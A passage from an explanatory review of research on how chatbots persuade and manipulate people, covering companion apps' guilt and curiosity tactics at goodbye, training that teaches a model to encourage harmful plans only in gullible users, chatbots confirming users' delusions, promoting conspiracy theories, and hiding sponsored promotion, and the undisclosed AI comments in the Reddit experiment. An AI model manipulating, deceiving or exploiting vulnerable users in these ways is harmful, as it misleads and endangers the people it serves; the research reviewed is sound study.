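In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory likewise had no detectable effect on most measures, though it made people see the AI as slightly more of a friend. Warmth could partly mimic memory, since among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a cold one. Other studies cannot isolate the effect of memory. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), for example, the chatbot used every participant's history from the second session onwards.

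These null results are consistent with the small benefit of personal data in the *Levers* experiments, and they give good reason to doubt that memory alone makes a chatbot much more influential. But these chatbots had only a few weeks of summaries, while a user may confide in a companion chatbot for years. They also used their memories to give more relevant replies, whereas a manipulator would search them for weaknesses.

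Warmth can make a chatbot less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people about an invented city that was considering a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and an AI assistant then argued against them. The assistant was warm, explained everything in terms of the participant's job or hobbies, did both, or did neither. The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Warmth or tailoring alone lowered persuasion, but an assistant that combined them was about as persuasive as the plain one.

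People who trusted the assistant more changed their views more, but Yazan and colleagues found no sign that warmth or tailoring changed views by increasing trust. They measured trust after the conversation, so people may have reported trusting the assistant because it had persuaded them.

The warmth in this experiment consisted of greetings, praise such as "Great question" and emojis, which only slightly resembles friendship. In *CompanionSim* (2026), companion-like behaviour made women like and trust a chatbot less, and had no significant effect on men. Claims about having a relationship with the user lowered trust most consistently. People may well dislike such behaviour from a stranger and feel differently after a month, but time does not seem to solve the problem entirely, since the warmest chatbot in the four-week trial also put people off.

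The effect of approval is harder to judge. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and others in which flattering advice made people less willing to repair their conflicts with others. Such flattery supports what the user already thinks. A persuader would have to reward people for moving toward a new view, and none of these trials made approval depend on the opinion a person expressed.

In the 2026 trials, Akbulut and colleagues studied repeated contact with a chatbot that had no position to argue for, while Yazan and colleagues studied persuasion in a single conversation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) comes closer to combining the two. In its first experiment, the researchers told an assistant to build rapport, win the participant's trust and argue for assigned answers to a series of questions, lying if that helped. However, each conversation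 could last only five minutes, and the same instructions called for both rapport and persuasion, so comparing this assistant with no assistant would not show how much the rapport contributed.

### Emotional appeals to keep people talking

The evidence that companion apps manipulate people into staying is much clearer. Their owners benefit from longer use because they earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six popular apps. On five of them, an average of 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which was designed for wellbeing, never did.

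The apps had been replying to simulated users, so the researchers ran a separate experiment to measure the effect on people. In it, 1,161 American adults chatted with a test companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time people stayed | Messages they sent |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you", with a plea not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
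| A complaint that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of it. In a sample of conversations that continued, three quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to leave. These tactics fit the definition of manipulation well because they exploit curiosity and politeness without giving the person a good reason to stay.

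The tactics also changed the behaviour they targeted, but only slightly, with even the most effective one extending conversations by less than a minute and a half. Participants had said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may have been happy to carry on.

The tactic also did not depend on a relationship. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after 5 minutes of chat as after 15. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that guilt might work better in a much longer or more intimate relationship.

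When people judged written versions of these exchanges, the reply about grabbing the user's arm raised their intention to stop using the app from 46 to 74 on a 100-point scale. The hint, which was the tactic that kept people longest, did not raise that intention at all, so companies have little commercial reason to drop the hint.

Companions can also prolong use in gentler ways. Users in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that ended every turn with another question. One student's companion told him to enjoy his day and report back that night after studying. More contact of this kind would give a persuader more chances to argue, but a longer conversation doesn't necessarily change the user's opinion.

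### Evidence from friends and listeners

Research on people gives indirect evidence that relationships strengthen influence. Schein, Vafa and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout*, studied an app for urging friends by text to vote in the 2018 US midterms. According to Columbia Data Science Institute's *Friend-to-Friend Texting May Be the Most Effective Voter Mobilization Tactic*, a friend's message raised turnout about as much as a visit from a canvasser. A text takes far less effort than a visit, so the friendship may have made up for the weaker medium.

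The estimate is uncertain because people did not always follow their random assignment and the records of who voted contained errors. It also measures an effect on turnout, and a friend who reminds someone to vote usually isn't trying to change their mind. The friend may ask the following week whether they voted. A companion chatbot can ask too, but its user may not mind disappointing it.

However, Santoro, Broockman and colleagues found in a field experiment, reported in *Listen for a change?*, that added listening did not increase persuasion. Many scholars and campaigners believe that it does, because it lowers people's defences and improves their opinion of the persuader. Making users feel understood was one of the larger effects of a warm chatbot. If feeling heard does not make people more open to an argument, a companion could make its users feel much better understood and still persuade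 them no better than a stranger would.

Listening is only one part of a friendship, though. Friends also have a shared history and a reputation for good or bad advice, and the experiment on listening doesn't show how much those add.

### A trial that separates the relationship from the persuasion

A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning people to a warm companion or a plain assistant, and separately randomising whether their chatbot tries to persuade them to support a chosen policy. All participants would use their chatbot for the same number of minutes each day. For the first three weeks, no chatbot would mention the policy. In the fourth week, half the companions and half the assistants would argue for it, using the same claims and about the same number of words.

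Invented results, as average changes in scale points, might look like this:

| Chatbot | Argues for the policy | Does not argue | Effect of arguing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm companion | 16 | 3 | 13 |
| Plain assistant | 11 | 1 | 10 |

The relationship adds 3 points (13 − 10). Without the groups that heard no argument, it would seem to add 5 (16 − 11). The extra 2 points would come from something else about having a companion, such as a better mood when answering the survey.

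Detecting such a difference requires a large trial. If a relationship doubled the effect of Kalla's open conversation (0.36 standard deviations), a trial would need about 970 people for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If a relationship increased the effect by 50%, the trial would need about 3,900 people, roughly twice as many as Kirk and colleagues studied.

Researchers should have some of the people with a companion hear the argument from an unfamiliar chatbot instead. If these people changed their views just as much, the companion would have made them more open to AI in general, and trust in that particular companion would not explain the result. Researchers could also randomly ask some people to talk for 5 minutes a day and others for 20, which would separate the effect of heavy use from the traits of people who become heavy users. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion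 Chatbot Use* (2025) has two more useful features, a control group that played word games and a check four weeks later on who was still using the chatbot.

The trial would carry some risk for participants. In Kirk and colleagues' data, for every 23 people who had a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one, one additional person showed a pattern of wanting the AI more but liking it less. At that rate, there would be roughly 80 additional cases among the approximately 1,900 people in the two companion groups. Researchers would need to monitor participants, choose a policy where a temporary change of opinion does little harm, and explain the persuasion to participants afterwards.

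If the relationship added little to the effect, estimates from conversations with strangers would be a reasonable guide to companions, and concern could shift to how often people talk with them. If it added a lot, researchers could repeat the trial, varying memory, timing, approval and choice one at a time to find the cause.

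## People who are affected more than the average

A trial of companion chatbots would report one average for each group, but very different individual effects can produce the same average. In each of the three invented groups below, ten people talk with the same chatbot, and the average effect per conversation is 4 scale points.

| Group | Effect on each person | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves slightly | +4 for all ten people | 4 |
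| One person moves greatly | +40 for one person, 0 for the other nine | 4 |
| Some people move away | +12 for five people, −4 for the other five | 4 |

In the top group, the chatbot might change the result of a close vote, even though no individual changes much. In the middle group, only one of the ten people changes their opinion. Researchers call effects heterogeneous when the same treatment changes some people or groups more than others, as in the middle and bottom groups.

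### Why before-and-after scores do not show who is susceptible

Sorting participants by how far their ratings changed would not reliably identify the person who moved by 40, because ratings also change for other reasons. In the free-buses example, person G only talked about cooking and still rose by 6 points. The effect on one person is the difference between their rating after the persuasive conversation and the rating they would have given after the neutral one, and no participant can give both.

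Suppose a chatbot raises everyone's rating by exactly 4 points, and ratings also drift at random between the two surveys, with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 55 of every 1,000 people who talk with the chatbot will see their ratings rise by 20 points or more. They will look highly persuadable, although the chatbot affected them no more than anyone else. In a control group of 1,000, about 23 people's ratings will rise just as far without their hearing any argument.

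Comparing the spread of changes in the two groups gives a rough check. If one person in ten moved by 40 points and the rest did not move, the standard deviation among people who talked with the chatbot would be about 15.6 instead of 10, which a large experiment would detect. If only one person in a thousand moved by 40 points, the standard deviation would be 10.08 and the average effect would be 0.04 points. An ordinary persuasion experiment would miss both the wider spread and the average effect.

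### Differences between groups

Researchers can compare average effects across groups they define before the conversation, such as younger and older people. A characteristic associated with a larger or smaller effect is called a moderator.

Hackenburg and colleagues planned 14 such comparisons in their 2026 experiments, covering 49 subgroups defined by demographic, political and psychological characteristics. AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 subgroups, by 3.3 to 9.0 scale points. A real difference can fail to reach significance in a small subgroup, so the other four results don't show that humans were as persuasive as AI.

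AI's advantage varied with two characteristics after a correction for the number of tests. It was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement with the policy and 3.7 among those at the 75th, perhaps partly because people who already agreed had less room to increase their agreement. The advantage was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4).

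These results measure AI's lead over humans, not how far AI moves people. Suppose AI moves younger people by 20 points and humans move them by 14, while AI moves older people by 8 points and humans move them by 2. AI's lead is 6 points in both groups, but younger people are two and a half times as susceptible to AI. AI can therefore lead almost everywhere even if some groups are much more susceptible to it than others.

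Microtargeting only works if groups respond differently to the same message, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that researchers dispute whether they do. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that AI messages customised to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This could be because most people respond to the same arguments, or because people differ in ways that the customisation missed.

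### Differences between countries

The largest differences in the chatbot experiments are between elections. In the American study by Lin and colleagues, Harris supporters moved just over 2 points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine, while Trump supporters moved 3.9 points towards Harris. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots shifted candidate ratings by about 10 points on average.

Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and Harris, so a few more facts may have made less difference to them. But the candidates, languages and stage of the campaign also differed, and researchers cannot randomly assign people to a country, so Canadians and Poles are not necessarily more persuadable than Americans. The comparison still shows that an estimate from one election may be badly wrong for another.

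By contrast, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) concluded from 59 randomised experiments that political advertisements have small effects regardless of context, message, sender or receiver. The two findings can be reconciled. A group that responds twice as strongly as the average differs from it by only half a point when the average effect is half a point, but by 4 points when the average effect is 4 points. Conversations have larger effects than advertisements, so differences between groups can matter more, and the uniformity of advertising effects is weak evidence that conversations affect everyone alike.

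### False and exaggerated subgroup findings

A researcher who tests enough subgroups will find a difference even if there is none. With the usual threshold, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. Across 14 independent tests, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%.

Hackenburg and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results a study declares significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets the strictest threshold for the smallest (a low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a result). With 14 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/14, or about 0.0036, the next below twice that, and so on. All results up to the largest p-value that is below its threshold count as significant. Initial attitude and issue knowledge both had p-values below 0.001, so they passed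 even the strictest threshold.

The search for a human who could beat AI had the same problem on a larger scale. The researchers made 318 estimates for individual persuaders, counting the coached debaters twice, and three came out above AI at the 5% threshold. About 16 would have done so by chance if every persuader had been exactly as good as AI, so reporting only those three would give a misleading impression of exceptional talent.

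Significant subgroup findings also tend to be too large. Suppose the true difference between two groups is 2 points and the standard error, which measures how much an estimate varies by chance, is also 2 points. An estimate must then be at least 3.9 points in either direction to be significant, so a significant estimate in the right direction will be at least about double the true difference. About one study in six will produce such an estimate, and these estimates will average 5 points. If journals mostly publish significant results, readers will mostly see these inflated estimates.

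### Sixteen times the sample

A larger sample reduces the exaggeration but not the rate of false positives. A study needs far more people to reliably detect a difference between groups than to detect an average effect. If n people take part, half of them in the control group, and ratings have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the average effect is 2s/√n.

To compare two equal subgroups, a researcher estimates the effect in each from n/2 people. Each estimate has a standard error of 2s/√(n/2). The difference between them, which statisticians call an interaction, has a standard error of 4s/√n, twice that of the average effect.

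If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, it is four times as hard to distinguish from zero. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the study needs 16 (4²) times as many people.

A study needs about 240 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as that of Kalla's open conversation (0.36 standard deviations). It needs far more to detect a difference of 0.18 between two subgroups, especially when one subgroup is small.

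| Size of the smaller subgroup | Sample compared with the average effect | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of participants | 16 times | 3,900 |
| 10% | 44 times | 10,800 |
| 1% | 404 times | 98,000 |

Adjusting for people's starting ratings reduces all these numbers, but not the ratios between them. Without it, even the *Levers* experiments, with 76,977 participants, would have too few participants for the last row. A typical persuasion study that reports no subgroup differences has usually ruled out only very large differences between very large groups.

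### Training that singles out susceptible users

An AI system may find susceptible people more easily than researchers can, because it only needs a cue that predicts which reply will get approval, while researchers have to prove that these people differ from others.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to earn a thumbs-up from another language model that played the user. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as taking drugs. Most approved of responsible advice, but a minority approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Each user had a short description, and the descriptions of this minority hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist.

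The model learned to encourage the harmful plans of a minority of users, even when that minority was only 2%, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when no one was described as gullible.

Training can reward manipulation even if nobody wants it to. In a made-up example with 100 users, responsible advice pleases 98 and encouragement pleases the other two. A model that treats everyone alike can earn at most 98 thumbs-up, but one that tells the two groups apart can earn 100.

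The result did not show up in averages. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not distinguish the model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible from the original model. A tester who sampled 50 of these users at random would have a 36% chance of including no susceptible users.

The remedies were unreliable too. In the therapy setting, mixing in safety examples improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful replies, even when the examples made up three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In a travel-booking setting, however, this filtering led the chatbot to talk users out of booking instead of lying that a failed booking had succeeded.

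The study's measurements of model behavior are now mainly of historical interest. Its largest model had 27 billion parameters, and no real people took part, so it cannot be used to estimate how many people such a model would harm. Its lasting contribution is the mechanism it describes, which requires only that some real users reward bad replies.

### Severe cases in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai, all from one week in December 2025, by their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average.

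This pattern rewarded manipulation in the simulation, though people who rate conversations may be unusual. The pattern does not show that Claude learned to single anyone out. Sharma and colleagues also found that a preference model, which scores replies during training, sometimes gave the more distorting reply a higher score, even though its makers had trained it to score helpful, honest and harmless replies highly.

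Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about one in 1,300. In a typical case, a chatbot answered "CONFIRMED" when a user described being watched by a network of relatives and government agencies. The user usually introduced the belief, asked the chatbot to agree and built on each reply, and the claims grew as the conversation went on.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Both the potential for distortion and signs that it had occurred were more common when users were vulnerable, were attached to the chatbot or treated it as an authority. These are correlations, so a crisis, for example,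 may have led someone both to the chatbot and to a false belief.

The researchers separated potential from actual distortion, and identified actual distortion from signs such as a user acting on a false belief. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. In the conversations with distorted actions, people sent messages the AI had drafted and later regretted them, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates could be higher, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot. They could also be lower, because in so rare a category even occasional classifier errors can account for many of the cases found. More than 95% of the main classifier's ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but that standard treats a rating of "moderate" as agreeing with one of "severe".

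At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs. The scale position applies the same multiplication to votes, but the harm is different. An average shift of a few points matters only if it adds up across voters, whereas one person's delusion can be a disaster even if nobody else's beliefs change.

### How many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania

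OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (extreme energy and often grandiose ideas). It also estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% showed possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The categories overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people more than once.

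The Decoder multiplied 0.07% by roughly 800 million weekly users, which gives about 560,000 people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number of weekly users above 900 million in February but gave no new rate. Applying the old rate to the new total gives 630,000, an increase that comes only from the growth in users.

OpenAI called the rate an initial estimate that could change materially, and warned that detecting rare cases means accepting false alarms. Suppose 5 users in 10,000 actually show signs. A detector that finds four of them and wrongly flags three of the other 9,995 would flag 7 in 10,000, or 0.07%. Three of those seven would be false alarms, even though the detector wrongly flags only about one in 3,300 users without signs.

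Even a perfect count would measure prevalence, the number of people who have a condition at a given time, rather than the number of people ChatGPT harmed. Some of the 560,000 would have had the same symptoms without a chatbot. ChatGPT may have made others worse, and it may have persuaded some to see a doctor. If it worsened the condition of one in a hundred, that would be 5,600 people, and if one in ten, 56,000. The prevalence does not show which figure is closer to the truth. It would not fall even if every reply became safe, because users would still describe their symptoms. Multiplying it by 52 would not give a yearly total either, since many of the same people probably appear week after week.

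To estimate harm, researchers need to know what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot. The available clinical evidence does not establish this. According to BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?*, researchers at Aarhus University searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish patients for mentions of AI use, and one of them concluded that prolonged use appears to reinforce delusions. Such a search can find troubling cases but cannot give a reliable rate of harm, because a record mentions a chatbot only if the subject comes up and a clinician writes it down. BGR also quotes the psychiatric researcher Hamilton Morrin, who says that AI might amplify delusions in people already vulnerable to psychosis, while experts disagree about whether it can cause psychosis in anyone else.

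Individual cases can be very serious. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a Wall Street Journal report linking at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to extended ChatGPT conversations in 2025, but notes that these links do not establish cause. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, the model behind many of the complaints, and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions. A rate of harm measured on the old model could therefore be too high for the new one, even if just as many users show symptoms.

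These cases are a good reason not to treat a small average effect as proof of safety, but they are poor evidence for mass political manipulation. A chatbot that agrees with a frightened person's suspicions is not moving that person towards a view somebody else chose, and whatever makes one user in a thousand vulnerable may be absent in the rest.

### Who is missing from paid samples

The persuasion experiments could hardly have detected such harm. Hackenburg and colleagues had 6,923 participants on the receiving end of conversations. If 0.07% of them had shown signs of psychosis or mania, there would have been about five cases, spread across the AI, human and control conversations.

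Probably fewer than five participants were in an acute crisis. Participants had to be adults, speak fluent English, belong to a survey website and choose to take part, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed an engagement check. Someone in an acute crisis is unlikely to get through all these steps. Between 3.5% and 5% of the people matched with a partner also left before giving a final answer, and a badly upset participant could easily have been one of them.

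The experiments include no one under 18. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a panel of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, of whom 13.1% consulted generative AI for mental health advice. Stanford researchers found that 24% of a representative sample of 2,000 American adults had used language models for mental health purposes. In another survey, the share was 49% among people who reported mental health problems. People who might be more vulnerable are therefore common among chatbot users, but they rarely use a chatbot as the participants do, to discuss an assigned policy for 15 minutes.

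Researchers often correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to groups it underrepresents. If a sample has too few older people, each one can count for more. This fails when a group is absent from the sample, or when the people who take part differ from the rest of their group in some way that nobody measured.

Many people who avoid surveys may also avoid political conversations, or distrust chatbots and ignore them, so the people missing from these experiments are not necessarily all more susceptible. Leaving them out may make the experiments overstate the average effect while also missing a few extreme cases of harm.

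No ethics board should let researchers recruit people with psychosis and assign them a chatbot that feeds their delusions. A company could instead randomise a safeguard, such as a stronger prompt to take a break, among its existing users. If the safeguard cut the share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania by a fifth, from 0.07% to 0.056%, a trial would need about 500,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. No university could recruit that many people, but they would make up only about one in 900 ChatGPT users. The trial would also need an outcome from outside the chat, such as hospital admissions, because users annoyed by the new prompts may stop telling the chatbot what they believe.

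## Deception, hidden motives and disclosure

Researchers cannot ethically assign people in a crisis to a harmful chatbot, but they have tested several kinds of deception on ordinary adults. "Deception" covers four things that can occur separately. Suppose a chatbot's goal is to get a lonely shop owner to support free buses.

- It makes a false claim if it invents a city where free buses doubled ridership.
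- It conceals its aim if it poses as a neutral adviser while a bus company pays for its arguments.
- It conceals its identity if it pretends to be a human neighbour.
- It exploits her emotions if it plays on her fear of being stranded at home.

An adviser who is secretly paid may use only true facts, and a chatbot that admits to being an AI can still lie. An experiment that changes more than one of deception, hidden motives and disclosure at once can't show which one made the difference.

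### False claims

In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI model with web search check the chatbots' claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. Most changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasion, in scale points | Share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
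| Reward model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Instruction to fabricate information (one Llama model) | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that false claims are a by-product of making more claims of every kind, rather than a cause of persuasion. Instructing the model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive, and the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. But the fabrication test was weak because the instructions raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which is one extra false claim in every four conversations of ten claims each.

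In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the chatbot made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. An average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim. People running a campaign only to persuade could therefore spread many more falsehoods without instructing the chatbot to make any.

Listeners' own judgment offers little protection against inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants barely sensed when claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05), and the feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

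### Conspiracy theories

A chatbot can usually argue for either side of a policy with true claims, so it has little need to lie. Conspiracy theories are a harder test because most of them are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued either for or against it. The table shows the results when the researchers told the AI to argue for the theory.

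| Model | Change in belief, in scale points | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

Belief in the theory fell by 12.1 points when GPT-4o without safeguards argued against it and rose by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. The sizes of these changes were not significantly different, so the truth had no clear advantage on average. It did have an advantage among large changes, since 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

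The instruction to be accurate cut GPT-4o's effect by about 60%. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory, where belief fell. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. Lying therefore seems to help a persuader whose case is weak, although this comparison is between separate experiments, so participants were not randomised between the two conditions.

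The remaining effect shows that true statements can mislead. A chatbot can mention that governments have secretly tested chemicals on their citizens and that aircraft leave white trails, and let the reader connect the two. A fact-checker checking each claim separately would find no errors.

Among the newer models, a higher share of false claims did not go with greater persuasion. Claude had the largest effect, but its share of false claims was about half that of Grok or Gemini. This is weak evidence because it comes from only three models, which differ in many other ways. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow its instructions and argued against the theories, so a developer can evidently build a model that resists this use.

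People trusted AI more after it misled them. Their trust rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when GPT-4o without safeguards promoted a theory, and by 0.37 when it argued against one. A second conversation, in which an AI rebutted the false claims, lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction. Outside a study, people misled by a chatbot would not normally get such a correction.

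The effect on what people would say publicly was smaller. Costello and colleagues had participants write a mock social media post before and after talking with one of the four newer models. When the AI argued against the theory, the proportion of people who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the AI promoted the theory, any increase was under 9 points and none was significant. All the participants were unsure at the start, so the experiments don't show how far a chatbot could move a firm sceptic.

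### Concealed aims

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested hidden motives in a shopping experiment. They asked 2,012 American readers to choose an e-book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

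| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide the promotion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

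The detection score is the share of the books a person identified as promoted that were in fact promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias received a score of zero.

A company can conceal a sponsorship by not mentioning it, and it can also tell the chatbot to hide its promotion of the sponsored books. Not mentioning the sponsorship had at most a modest benefit, since disclosure lowered the sponsored share by only 5.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Telling the chatbot to hide the promotion cut its gain over the 20% baseline by about half. To avoid notice, the chatbot wrote less about the sponsored books, tailored its praise less to the reader and described the other books more fairly. Together, such differences in tactics and wording accounted for over 90% of the lost effect.

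A seller therefore faces a trade-off between influence and secrecy, which may also partly explain why Kalla's covert political chatbot had so little effect. But the chatbot that hid its promotion still sold nearly twice as many sponsored books as the search engine, and very few people could identify which books were sponsored. The promotion also required few lies. Even the chatbot that made no effort to hide its promotion rarely invented facts, and the tactic most closely associated with a sponsored choice was raising doubts about the alternatives.

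Participants had little at stake. When Salvi and colleagues offered $1 in place of the chosen book, more than 60% of people took the dollar. People who barely care which book they get are easy to redirect, and the researchers had also asked participants not to look the books up. The results are therefore better evidence about small purchases than about decisions like choosing a mortgage.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of Gemini 3 Pro, recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, two investment funds or two health supplements with a model that had a hidden goal, while a control group read one-sided information cards. The model was more effective than the cards on three of four outcomes in finance and three of four in public policy. In health,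 only one of the two versions of the model was more effective than the cards, and only on one outcome. The other version was less effective than the cards on a different outcome.

Both AI groups in the study had a model with a hidden goal, so the study does not measure the effect of hiding the goal. A third AI group whose chatbot announced its goal would have separated the effect of persuasion from the effect of concealment. The study also used invented funds, supplements and charities, and the researchers stopped people in the policy experiments from leaving the browser window to check.

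### Emotional exploitation

The DeepMind study is more informative about emotional pressure because the researchers told only one of two versions of the model to use manipulative tactics such as fear, guilt and false urgency. They gave the other version the same kind of hidden goal but told it not to deceive people. In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's, yet the two did not differ significantly on any policy outcome. The first version did better on a few non-policy outcomes, such as strengthening people's existing preference for a fund.

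In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, people's views tended to change less when the model appealed to fear and guilt, and more when it attacked other groups. The study did not randomise individual tactics, so the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

A much smaller trial, reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and Liu, 2025), found larger effects. It gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about money and personal conflicts. In the financial decisions, 62.3% moved towards harmful options with a manipulative AI, compared with 35.8% with a neutral one. In the personal conflicts, 42.3% did so with the manipulative AI and 12.8% with the neutral one. But the neutral AI did not try to steer people, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of steering from the effect of hiding it. Adding a set of psychological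 tactics to the manipulative AI did not increase these percentages, which were then 59.6% and 41.5%.

Both studies suggest that emotional tactics add little to a chatbot that is already pushing people towards a goal. But they tested brief encounters with a stranger, and guilt may depend on a relationship. The clearest effect of emotional pressure is still the one De Freitas and colleagues found in companion chatbots, which delayed people's goodbyes by about a minute.

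### Concealed identity and the Reddit experiment

In the 2025 survey experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that claimed to be human was no more persuasive than one that said it was an AI. Researchers from the University of Zurich studied hidden identity outside a survey, on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post opinions for others to challenge and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view.

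From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used semi-automated accounts to post AI-written comments under 1,061 posts without revealing that an AI had written them. According to their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, 17% of generic AI comments and 18% of AI comments tailored to the post's author earned a delta, compared with 9% of comments from a model that imitated the forum's style and about 3% of comments by people.

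The experiment was an ethical failure. The university's ethics committee approved it, and a researcher checked each comment for harmful content, but the forum's users had not agreed to take part and had no chance to refuse. For the tailored comments, the team used another AI model to infer a person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their past contributions. The team planned to tell the community only after the experiment had ended.

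The results are also weak evidence of AI's advantage over people:

- The researchers did not randomise the human comments. The AI answered only posts that needed no recent knowledge, and another model picked the best of 16 drafts. The human figure includes casual replies.
- Authors or moderators deleted more than half of the posts, and the researchers dropped these, leaving 478. If the three AI groups were equal in size, about 70 posts awarded a delta. If none of the deleted posts would have done so, the rate falls from about 15% to 7%. This is still more than twice the human rate, so deletions alone don't explain the gap.
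- A delta can mark a small concession, and people who post on this forum have asked for counterarguments.

No account revealed that it was an AI, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding this made the comments more persuasive. The team reports that no user raised the possibility that an AI had written the comments, which suggests that concealment is easy.

### Labels on AI-written text

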